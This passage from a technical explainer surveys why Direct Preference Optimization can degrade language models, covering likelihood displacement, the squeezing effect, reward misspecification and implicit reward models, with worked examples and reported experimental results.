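Suppose one member gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05. Leaving aside a correction that puts the members on a common scale, PEPO takes the minimum for each response, which gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. It then rescales these to add up to one, giving about 0.77, 0.15 and 0.08. Averaging the two members would have given the third response 0.225.

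PEPO does better than χPO in a toy experiment with three responses. The best response makes up 93% of the data, but the reference policy gives it a probability of only 0.00025. χPO therefore treats the response's high estimated reward as unreliable and chooses a worse one. PEPO finds the best response because every subset of the data contains plenty of evidence for it.

PEPO's guarantee depends on single-policy concentrability and does not require knowing C or how the responses were generated. But it applies only to the tabular setting, in which every response has its own adjustable probability. The bound on the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, so it is too loose to be informative for language models. The theorem would also require more than 15,000 ensemble members for 200-token responses, while the experiments used between two and four.

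Those experiments trained models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. Llama-3-70B then judged their answers to 805 prompts against the starting model's answers. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then clearly dropped, while PEPO's rose and levelled off once the ensemble was large enough. For a Llama model, the win rate at each method's best epoch was 76% with PEPO and 71% with χPO. For a Mistral model, the rates were 87% and 83%. Having too many models in the ensemble made results worse, because each had less training data.

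It's less clear that pessimism caused the gain. The researchers also tried scoring a response by the members' average probability minus a multiple of their standard deviation. For an ensemble of three, the theoretical multiple is 1.4, but about 0.1 worked better, which is close to plain averaging. The members start from the same model, so they could share a mistake about unseen responses, and taking the minimum would not correct it. All the main runs used one random seed.

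PEPO also has practical drawbacks. Sampling exactly from the combined policy took about 80 hours for the 805 prompts on one A100 processor. A faster version, which takes the minimum at each token, took 1.25 hours including the judging. PEPO produces an ensemble rather than a single model, so developers can't easily train it further.

### Does training find the bad solutions?

Gradient descent will not necessarily reach the many bad policies that fit the data. Neural networks routinely have far more parameters than their data can determine, yet they often generalise well. In the contradictory example, training starts at the reference policy, where the margin is already zero. The gradients from the two comparisons cancel, so a step that uses both would leave the policy unchanged rather than move it towards a bad one.

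The tree experiment is one reply, because ordinary training moved the probability there. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), which introduced the method that matches margins to a reward model's scores, gives another. It proves that, for a policy that gives each word a single score whatever its position or context, gradient descent on the DPO loss steadily lowers an upper limit on the chosen response's probability. The probability moves to sequences made up only of the words that most distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one.

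In a simple example, a model has a vocabulary of four words (good, bad, film and the) and writes three-word responses, all equally likely at first. The chosen response is "good good film" and the rejected one is "bad bad film". Training raises the score of "good" and lowers that of "bad" by the same amount. The chosen response's probability rises from 1.6% to a peak of about 6.7%, then falls. With β at 0.1, it is 3.7% when the margin reaches 1.2, while "good good good", which appeared in no comparison, has a probability of 75%. A real language model takes context into account, so this example proves only that gradient descent doesn't always stop probability from moving to responses outside the data.

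*Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that its experiments on real models confirm a shift of probability towards responses outside the data during training. A typical response of 200 tokens has a probability of around 10⁻²⁰, so nearly everything a language model writes is absent from the preference data even before DPO begins. The effect of the shift therefore depends on which unseen responses gain probability.

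Some responses missing from the data may be better than those included. If the data contain only mediocre answers, a policy has to move probability to unseen ones to do better. Song and colleagues construct a case in which DPO does this correctly. The best response is missing from the data but shares features with responses that are included, so a policy that scores responses by those features can learn to prefer it. Without shared features, DPO can raise the probability of a poor response instead. Concentrability coefficients count each response separately, so they overstate the danger whenever a model generalises well.

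The theory also doesn't predict when during training a policy will get worse. Its guarantees apply to the policy with the lowest loss on a given dataset and improve as the number of pairs grows, whereas the Pythia runs got worse as they trained on more pairs. A plausible explanation is that the implicit reward is fairly accurate early in training, when the policy is still close to the reference, and that errors on poorly covered responses matter more as the policy moves away from it. Unlike an explanation that relies on repeated labels, this one could account for a decline within the first epoch.

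## Third explanation: probability leaves the chosen responses

The DPO loss can decrease even when the chosen response loses probability, as long as the rejected response's log-probability falls further. Ordinary training steps can cause this, and other responses then gain the probability that these two have lost.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this likelihood displacement. It calls the displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. Researchers have not settled the matter, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue for DPO and its variants.

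### How one step can lower both responses

All of a model's responses depend on the same parameters, so a step that changes one response's probability usually changes the other's too. Write g_c for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, and g_r for the rejected response's. A DPO step moves the parameters along g_c − g_r. For a small step, the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

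chosen: |g_c|² − g_c · g_r

rejected: g_c · g_r − |g_r|²

The product g_c · g_r is large when changes that make one response more likely also make the other more likely. The difference between the two lines is |g_c − g_r|², which is never negative, so the margin never shrinks. But the chosen response becomes less likely whenever g_c · g_r is greater than |g_c|².

Suppose g_c has length 1, g_r has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, so their inner product is 1.6. The chosen response's log-probability falls by 0.6 units and the rejected one's by 2.4, so the margin grows by 1.8 even though both responses become less likely.

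*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this gradient entanglement. The more closely the two gradients point in the same direction, the smaller the difference in length needed to lower the chosen response's probability. If their cosine is 0.99, the chosen response loses probability when the rejected response's gradient is just over 1% longer than its own. If the chosen response's gradient is longer by that much instead, both responses gain probability.

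### Preferring No to Never

Earlier work had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, interference between training examples or the length of responses. Razin and colleagues removed the last two factors by training on a single prompt with one-token responses. In each prompt, the model had to say whether it agreed with a statement. The researchers first fine-tuned three models on the chosen answers. Each DPO run then used one randomly selected prompt, and the table gives averages over ten prompts.

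| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "no", but also "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no", but also "yes" and "yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
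| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", but also "maybe", "no" and "never" |

A variant is the same word with different capitalisation or a leading space, which the model treats as a separate token. Llama's fall from 0.99 to 0.03 is harmless because the model still answers yes. The falls are catastrophic where the chosen and rejected tokens mean nearly the same thing and the opposite answer gains probability. These figures are the largest drops at any point in training, so some of the probability may have recovered later.

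Razin and colleagues found similar results with IPO, whose loss sets a finite target gap, and with models that had not been fine-tuned before DPO. Displacement can therefore occur even when the loss has a finite target, and without an earlier fine-tuning stage.

Their explanation starts from a language model's last layer. The model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, its hidden embedding h. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list, called its unembedding. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get the token's logit, or raw score. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training on a pair moves h in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's, so whatever the two unembeddings have in common cancels.

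An invented example shows how this can raise the probability of the opposite answer. Each token has two numbers, the first for agreement and the second for emphasis. "No" is (−1, 0), "Never" is (−1.2, 1) and "Yes" is (1, 0). The hidden embedding starts at (−1.5, −1), which makes "No" the likeliest answer. Training moves it in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (0.2, −1). This mostly reduces emphasis, but it also slightly increases agreement, because "Never" is a stronger denial than "No".

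| Distance moved, in multiples of (0.2, −1) | No | Never | Yes | DPO loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 32% | 3% | 0.693 |
| 2 | 85% | 5% | 9% | 0.595 |
| 5 | 73% | 0.2% | 27% | 0.467 |
| 10 | 27% | under 0.01% | 73% | 0.303 |

At first "No" gains, because it receives most of the probability that "Never" loses. Once "Never" has almost no probability left, further training moves probability from "No" to "Yes". The loss keeps falling throughout, but stopping early would have left a better model.

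Razin and colleagues prove that, in the one-token case, the chosen token's probability falls faster when the chosen and rejected tokens have similar unembeddings. It also falls faster when there are likely tokens, such as "Yes" here, whose unembeddings point along the difference between the chosen and rejected unembeddings.

### Finding the harmful pairs

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings matter as well as the unembeddings, because the model computes a new one at every token. Let H_c be the sum of the hidden embeddings over the chosen response's tokens, and H_r the same sum for the rejected response. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score of a pair as

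CHES = H_c · H_r − H_c · H_c

This score has the same form as the condition on the gradients, and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. If H_c is (3, 1) and H_r is (4, 2), the score is 14 − 10 = 4. If H_r is (1, −2) instead, the score is 1 − 10 = −9. Computing the scores takes one pass of the model over the data and no training.

The derivation of the CHES score assumes that training can adjust each hidden embedding separately, and it sets a group of varying coefficients to 1, so the score has to be tested empirically. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs at five points across the range of scores, and trained a model on each group. In the groups with low scores, the chosen responses became more likely. The higher a group's score, the less favourable the change in its chosen responses' log-probability,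 without exception, and in the high-scoring groups the log-probability fell.

Two simpler measures failed the same test. One compared only the final hidden embeddings of the two responses. The other was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response's text into the other's. Earlier work had linked edit distance to displacement, but responses with similar text do not always have similar representations in the model.

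The score also depends on response length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses are positive, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response is often longer than the chosen one.

### A model that learned to refuse less

The most worrying result in *Unintentional Unalignment* comes from an attempt to make two chat models safer. For each unsafe prompt in a benchmark called SORRY-Bench, Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from the model being trained. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them.

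After DPO on these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell to similar levels. The pairs were not designed to trade some safety for helpfulness, a compromise developers often accept.

The likely cause is that the models were already fairly safe. For more than 70% of the prompts, both sampled responses were refusals, so training kept pushing apart two responses that meant the same thing, much as it had with "No" and "Never". Refusal rates also dropped when the researchers trained only on these pairs or only on pairs of two non-refusals, as they had on the full dataset.

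They tried three remedies:

- Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, raised the refusal rate.
- Adding a supervised term to the loss, which rewards the policy for giving the chosen response a high probability, also prevented the drop, but refusals increased less than with filtering.
- Replacing the pairs with SORRY-Bench's own responses, which came from many different models and had human labels, made the chosen responses more likely and avoided the drop.

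Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again above that. Filtering therefore means discarding at least 85% of the dataset, so a developer with few pairs might prefer the supervised term. Still, the result suggests that choosing pairs with clearly different responses can matter more than fixing the loss.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a second way for chosen responses to lose probability, which depends on how unlikely the rejected response is. It follows from the softmax function. Take one position in a response, let p be a token's probability there, and let s be the size of the step. Pushing one token down changes the logits as follows:

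token pushed down: falls by s · (1 − p)

every other token: rises by s · p

The tokens that are already likely gain the most probability. The table shows one step of size 1 from the same starting point, with four possible tokens.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 70% | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| Push D down | 80.6% | 14.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Push A down | 59.6% | 28.1% | 10.0% | 2.3% |
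| Push D down and B up | 52.6% | 40.8% | 6.0% | 0.6% |

Pushing D down lowers its probability by only 1.6 percentage points, but A gains 10.6. The other 9 points come from B and C, which the step did not target. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that the pushed token always loses probability and that the most likely of the remaining tokens always gains. The effect is stronger when the distribution is more concentrated or the pushed token is less likely. If the step instead pushes down A, which the model often produces, every other token gains.

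Rejected responses written by people or by other models tend to contain tokens with low probability under the policy, so they resemble D more than A. Ren and Sutherland give this as a reason DPO often works better on responses sampled from the policy itself.

In the last row of the table, the same step also raises B with equal force, so the extra boost to A cancels exactly and B gains a lot. This happens at the first token where the chosen and rejected responses differ, because both tokens follow the same text. Later tokens follow different text, so training lowers each rejected token without raising a chosen token in the same context. The effect of this squeezing on the chosen response then depends on how the model's parameters connect the two contexts, which Ren and Sutherland leave to future work.

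Their experiments fit the theory. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked responses that were not in the training data, such as ChatGPT's paraphrases of the chosen and rejected responses. During DPO, the chosen responses typically gained a little probability, then lost it. The paraphrases also became less probable, and the probability of those based on rejected responses fell faster.

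To find out where the probability had gone, the researchers added up the log-probabilities of the most likely token at each position in the chosen response. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. The model predicts each of these tokens from the preceding text of the chosen response, so together they do not form a response that the model would write. But the rise shows that the model's predictions became much more concentrated, which makes repeated phrases more likely. Fine-tuning for longer before DPO, which also concentrates the predictions, made the later falls in probability steeper.

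If the problem is that the rejected responses are unlikely, making them more likely before DPO should help. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned one model on both the chosen and the rejected responses and another on the chosen ones alone, then gave both the same DPO training. Two judges compared the two models' answers.

| Epochs of DPO | Win rate of the model fine-tuned on both, ChatGPT as judge | Claude as judge |
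|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

Training the model on bad answers made it slightly worse before DPO, as one would expect, but better after it. The size of the gain varies by judge. The models compared had equal amounts of DPO, so the comparison doesn't show whether the remedy beats ordinary DPO stopped at its best point.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, found the same sequence in a toy model with four prompts and ten possible responses. The chosen responses gained probability, then lost it to two responses that were not in any preference pair. The effect was mildest when the chosen and rejected responses both started out likely. They attribute the decline to the gradient with respect to the rejected response's probability, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. This argument is weaker than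 it looks, because the growth depends on taking the gradient with respect to probability. With respect to log-probability, the gradients for the two responses always have the same size.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a more detailed account, in which lowering the probability of rejected responses makes errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. It proposes an optimiser that penalises this curvature.

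### Whether squeezing describes a whole training run

A result about one step may not carry over to thousands of steps in which the two pushes interact. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025, revised 2026). They split the DPO gradient into the part that raises the probability of chosen responses and the part that lowers the probability of rejected ones. They sampled responses from the final policy, then used the saved checkpoints to measure whether each part had been making those responses more likely.

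If squeezing determined where the policy ended up, the push on rejected responses should have moved it there. Wang and colleagues found no clear sign of this for prompts like those in the training data, where the push on chosen responses accounted for most of the movement towards the final responses. For prompts from a different dataset, the push on rejected responses moved the policy away from its final responses early in training and towards them later, while the push on chosen responses did the opposite.

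Removing the push that lowers the probability of rejected responses early in training reduced the win rate, and so did removing the push that raises the probability of chosen responses late in training. Lowering the probability of rejected responses therefore does some good even when it seems to work against the policy's eventual direction. Wang and colleagues then shifted the weight gradually from chosen to rejected responses during training, which outperformed ordinary DPO on the models they tried. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a strong push on rejected responses late in training is the main source of damage.

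But they had tuned their runs to be stable, so there may have been little damage to explain. Their measure also uses the final policy's responses as the endpoint, whether those responses are good or bad.

### Why some fall is expected

Rafailov and colleagues argue that falling probabilities for chosen responses need not be a fault. Developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen responses, so these responses resemble samples from it. Over samples from the reference policy, the average log-ratio equals −KL( π_ref ‖ π ). If the chosen responses are typical of that policy, their average log-ratio must therefore fall as soon as the policy being trained changes, even if it improves. For example, a policy that learns to write better summaries than those in its training data will give the training summaries less probability.

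In their 2024 scaling study, Rafailov and colleagues examined how this fall relates to quality by plotting win rates against the drop in the log-probability of held-out chosen responses. As that probability fell, the win rate first rose and then declined, much as it had when they plotted it against the usual KL divergence. They conclude that a fall need not be a problem and is even necessary for improvement.

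This argument seems right for the summaries, but it doesn't justify every fall in the chosen responses' probability. The identity holds only on average over the reference policy's samples, and a fine-tuned model never reproduces its training data perfectly. It also explains less when both the chosen and the rejected responses are sampled from the initial model, as they were in the refusal experiment. The identity requires the average over all of them to fall, but DPO could have achieved that by lowering the probability of the rejected responses alone. The identity also doesn't determine where the lost probability goes, and in that experiment much of it went to compliance with unsafe requests.

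The difference between benign and catastrophic displacement reconciles most of this evidence. A Reddit post has many acceptable summaries, so probability that leaves one good summary can easily go to another. For an unsafe request, the main alternative to refusing is complying. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in general chat training, since DPO usually improves scores there.

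The probability of the chosen responses is still worth monitoring. In Tang's customer-service experiments, the best warning of a damaged model was a negative implicit reward for the chosen responses. In the summarisation runs, however, the same signal appeared both while the model improved and while it got worse. Rafailov and colleagues did not identify which responses had become more probable when the win rate fell. Their curve is therefore compatible with catastrophic displacement late in training, but it is not evidence that displacement caused the decline.

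### Rebalancing the two pushes

Several methods try directly to keep the chosen responses from losing probability. DPO-Positive (2024) penalises the policy whenever a chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference policy. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) instead weakens the downward push on rejected responses according to how likely the two responses in the pair currently are. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for the cause in the choice of KL divergence as the measure of drift, and examines which other measures would prevent both probabilities from going to zero.

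Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, give a condition that applies to most of these losses. Every loss built on a pair's two log-probabilities moves the parameters along the same two gradients, g_c and g_r. The losses differ only in the weight they put on each. If r is the weight on the chosen response divided by the weight on the rejected one, and ρ is the cosine between the gradients, then a small step lowers the rejected response without lowering the chosen one when

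ρ · |g_r| / |g_c| ≤ r ≤ (1/ρ) · |g_r| / |g_c|

They call this range the disentanglement band. It applies when ρ is positive, which they found to be typical. Below the band both responses lose probability, and above it both gain. In the earlier example, with gradients of length 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.8, the band runs from 1.6 to 2.5. DPO always has r = 1, so it falls below the band.

| Weights on chosen and rejected | r | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
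|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (DPO) | 1 | −0.6 | −2.4 | +1.8 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 2 | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| 3 and 1 | 3 | +1.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |

A supervised term adds a constant to the weight on the chosen response. As the margin grows, DPO's own weights shrink towards zero but the constant stays, so r keeps increasing and may rise above the band. Chen and colleagues observed this with a loss called CPO, which includes a supervised term and often made both responses more likely.

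Their own method, reward calibration, keeps r near the middle of the band by setting it to |g_r| / |g_c|, which is 2 in the example. They estimate the two lengths from the model's output layer, so training takes only slightly longer for the larger models.

With Mistral-7B, calibration raised DPO's average score on six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. The gain was large mostly because the uncalibrated run had failed. It scored 23% on a test of mostly four-option science questions, about what guessing would give. Most of the loss functions that had worked without calibration improved by less than half a point. With Qwen2.5-7B, DPO gained 0.5 points. Keeping training inside the band seems to protect well against collapse, but it does little for runs that already worked.

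Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, test more directly whether restoring the chosen responses' probability restores quality. Their method multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a number f, usually a little below 1, so the expression inside σ becomes

r̂(chosen) − f · r̂(rejected)

At the start of training, this is equivalent to setting r to 1/f. They prove that, compared with a DPO step, one step changes the chosen response's log-probability by an amount proportional to

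(1 − f) · ( g_c · g_r )

and changes a smoothed measure of how well the policy ranks the pair by an amount proportional to

(1 − f) · ( g_c · g_r − |g_r|² )

When the two gradients are similar but the rejected response's gradient is longer, the first expression is positive and the second negative, so the chosen response gains probability but the ranking weakens. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, the first was positive for 71% of pairs and the second negative for 82%. In the second row of the table above, where f = 0.5, the chosen response gains probability but the margin grows only a third as fast.

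In the experiments, a smaller f did make the chosen responses more likely, but it made the policy worse at ranking pairs. On MT-Bench, where a judge model scores answers to chat questions out of ten, Llama-3-8B scored 6.51 with DPO, 6.74 with DPO-Shift at f = 0.9, and 6.12 with DPO-Shift at f = 0.5. With Qwen2-7B, no fixed value of f beat DPO's 6.88, but raising f gradually from 0.95 to 1 gave 7.04. At f = 1.05, Llama-3-8B soon produced unreadable text.

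At f = 0.95, the DPO-Shift policy had a perplexity of 4.5 on held-out chosen responses, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so DPO-Shift gave a typical token of a chosen response a probability of about 22%, compared with 5% for DPO. Yet at that setting its MT-Bench score was slightly below DPO's for Llama and identical for Qwen. DPO-Shift consistently beat DPO in head-to-head comparisons when f was close to 1, but the judge had the dataset's reference answer and instructions to reward closeness to it.

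## Fourth explanation: the log-ratio is a limited reward model

DPO can make a policy worse even with unlimited comparisons, no wrong labels and a training run that finds the lowest possible loss. This can happen because DPO uses the log-ratio as its reward model, and the log-ratio may be unable to express what people want. A network with a limited number of parameters can produce only some combinations of log-ratios. Log-ratios also depend heavily on the exact wording of a response, and some patterns of preference fit no reward function.

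### When the network cannot express the true reward

Theorem 1 in the original DPO paper holds only if the policy can be any probability distribution, but a real network is more limited. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyses what DPO does when the network can't express the true reward.

They show that DPO settles on the implicit reward with the lowest value of

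Σ n(A, B) · KL( p*(A, B) ‖ p(A, B) )

The sum runs over pairs of responses, and n(A, B) is the number of times the dataset compares A with B. The true probability that a judge prefers A is p*, and p is the probability predicted from the implicit rewards. If the network can express the true reward, every term can reach zero and the counts don't matter. If it can't, DPO can't fit every pair exactly, and it fits the most frequently compared pairs best.

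Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities in proportion to

( e^θ, e^−θ, 1 )

The reference policy has θ = 0, so it gives each response a probability of one third. Raising θ favours response 1 at the expense of response 2, and lowering it does the opposite. Responses 1 and 2 are both better than response 3, but no value of θ gives both of them a higher implicit reward than response 3.

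Suppose β is 10 and nearly all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. Their true rewards differ by 1 and their implicit rewards by βθ, so DPO sets θ to 0.1. The best response then loses probability, and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.97. Other datasets give different results, even though the judges' preferences are the same.

| Comparisons in the data | θ | Probabilities of 1, 2, 3 | Average reward |
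|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 2.00 |
| 1 with 3 | 0.10 | 0.367, 0.301, 0.332 | 1.97 |
| 1 with 2 | −0.05 | 0.317, 0.350, 0.333 | 2.02 |
| 2 with 3 | −0.20 | 0.269, 0.402, 0.329 | 2.07 |
| All three pairs equally | −0.04 | 0.319, 0.348, 0.333 | 2.01 |

RLHF with the correct reward function would give a θ of about −0.05 whichever pairs the dataset contained. Training only on comparisons of responses 2 and 3 gives a higher average reward, but it moves the policy four times as far. The reward then rises by 0.07 while the KL penalty is 0.13, so the policy scores worse than the reference on RLHF's objective.

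Better coverage wouldn't help here. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, so no policy can make any response more than three times as likely. The example therefore meets the global coverage condition that Song and colleagues found DPO needs, which shows the condition isn't sufficient. The result is also worse than ordinary likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response at least gains relative to the rejected one. Here response 1 gains relative to response 2, even though judges prefer response 2.

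A toy policy with one parameter exaggerates the problem, and the general analysis assumes a large β, which keeps the policy close to the reference. An explicit reward model is also a limited network. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared RLHF, DPO and online DPO, which trains on pairs sampled from the policy. It found that any of the three can outperform the others, depending on the type of misspecification.

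### AuxDPO

When a policy has few parameters, many different reward functions have the same best policy. Close to the reference policy, the reward affects RLHF's best parameters only through the average

E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π_ref(y | x) ]

taken over responses sampled from the reference policy. Adding an amount δ(x, y) to the reward changes nothing if the average of δ times the gradient is zero. In the example, this holds whenever responses 1 and 2 have the same δ. The true rewards can therefore be split into two parts:

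(2, 3, 1) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (2.5, 2.5, 1)

The policy can express the first part as an implicit reward, with θ = −0.05 when β = 10. The second part does not affect RLHF's best policy. DPO fails because it has to fit both parts with θ alone.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which fits the two parts jointly. It adds a trainable number δ to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset and penalises any δs that would change RLHF's best policy. In the example, AuxDPO recovers θ = −0.05 however unevenly the data cover the three pairs, provided each pair appears often enough to estimate its preference.

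They trained Llama-3.1-8B with four losses and had it answer questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test with ten options per question. In one set of runs, the training pairs came from UltraFeedback. In another, they came from MMLU-Pro itself, with a correct answer as the chosen response and a wrong one as the rejected response.

| Training pairs | Before training | DPO | IPO | DPO-Positive | AuxDPO |
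|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

DPO on UltraFeedback lowered scores in some subjects. In history, accuracy fell from 38% to 33% after DPO but rose to 47% after AuxDPO. DPO on UltraFeedback also made the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, worse at ranking pairs from another benchmark, while AuxDPO made it better.

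These are large gains, but they don't establish that AuxDPO works for the reason its designers give. If limited capacity is the problem, AuxDPO should help most when few parameters can change. Gopalan and colleagues tested this by training only the last layers of a network, or a small adapter. They report that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO in the most restricted settings, as the theory predicts, but it also beat DPO when all the parameters could change.

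That result is harder to explain with the theory. A fully trained model has billions of parameters, while the training set has only tens of thousands of pairs. With so few responses, their gradients will normally be independent of one another. The condition then holds exactly only when every δ is zero, which reduces AuxDPO to DPO. In practice, AuxDPO enforces the condition approximately, one batch at a time, and keeps the δs from shrinking to zero. The δs may then account for part of each label and weaken the updates, which would be a different benefit from the one the theory describes.

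### Rewards that depend on wording

A model with enough parameters to fit every training pair still has to rank responses it has never seen. Implicit rewards are usually worse at this than explicit reward models, even though the two can share the same starting model, data and loss. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigates why.

Explicit and implicit reward models differ only in how they compute the reward. An explicit model scores the hidden representation of the whole response, while an implicit model adds up the log-ratios of the individual tokens.

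Suppose training prefers "Yes" to "No" as the answer to a prompt, and the hidden representations stay fixed. The explicit reward model learns a direction that separates the representation of the prompt followed by "Yes" from that of the prompt followed by "No". "Sure" probably has a representation close to that of "Yes", so its score rises too. In the language model, the same training raises the logit of "Yes" and lowers that of "No". The logits of "Sure" and "Never" don't change, so these two tokens always have the same implicit reward.

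The example of "No" and "Never" in the discussion of likelihood displacement made the opposite simplification. It moved the hidden embedding but kept the tokens' unembeddings fixed, whereas real training changes both.

With longer responses, training can actively push synonyms the wrong way. Consider how raising one token's probability at some position affects another token at a position with a similar hidden representation. Razin and colleagues show that the effect is proportional to

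[1 if the tokens are the same, otherwise 0] − p − q + s

Here p is the probability of the second token in the first token's context, q is the probability of the first token in the second token's context, and s measures how much the two contexts' predictions overlap. Suppose both contexts predict three words with similar meanings, "agree" with probability 0.4 and "concur" and "support" with 0.3 each. Then s is 0.34. Training on "agree" has an effect of 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.34 = 0.54 on "agree" itself, but −0.3 − 0.4 + 0.34 = −0.36 on "concur", because the words' probabilities must sum to 1.

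Razin and colleagues demonstrated this with prompts that asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. Starting from four small language models, they trained explicit and implicit reward models on four chosen responses that agreed and four rejected ones that disagreed. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones ranked only 2% correctly. Guessing would have given 50%, so training on the original wording had reversed the implicit models' ranking of the paraphrases.

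They then used more realistic data and six chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one group of models on UltraFeedback. To change the wording of the test responses, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase them or translate them into French or Spanish. To change the subject, they tested the models on mathematics and code. They trained a second group on mathematics problems. For this group, they used another set of mathematics problems as the change of wording, and general chat and code as the change of subject. The table gives the share of pairs ranked correctly.

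| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Changed wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Changed subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Changed wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Changed subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The results fit the proposed mechanism well. Implicit rewards did much worse when the wording changed, and also on ordinary UltraFeedback test responses, which express familiar kinds of content in new words. But they did ten points better than explicit reward models when chat-trained models had to judge mathematics and code. The log-ratio is therefore not a worse reward model in every respect, though Razin and colleagues don't explain this advantage.

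They also ruled out two other differences as causes of the gap. Explicit reward models kept their advantage when they learned from every intermediate token, and removing the reference policy from implicit rewards did not close the gap.

In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, the implicit reward of a DPO-trained Llama model ranked 55% of pairs correctly, compared with 62% to 70% for three explicit reward models. The models were trained on different data, so the gap can't be attributed to the type of reward alone.

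All these experiments measure ranking, and in DPO runs a better ranking of held-out pairs has not reliably come with better responses. The mechanism still matters for the policy, because the policy and the implicit reward are the same network. If training makes one way of agreeing more probable and another less probable, the policy will tend to write the first more often and the second less often. This does little harm when the two are equally good.

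### Is judging easier than writing?

In theory, training a separate reward model on the same comparisons shouldn't help. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO have the same best policies if the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions. Scoring fresh responses with the reward model also adds no information about what people want, because the reward model learned only from the original comparisons.

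Swamy and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries with Pythia models. They used the DPO loss throughout, so the training algorithm couldn't explain any difference. For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, scored them with an explicit reward model, and trained on the best and worst. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned model as DPO and learned from the same preference pairs. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the following win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge.

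| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO for two epochs | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

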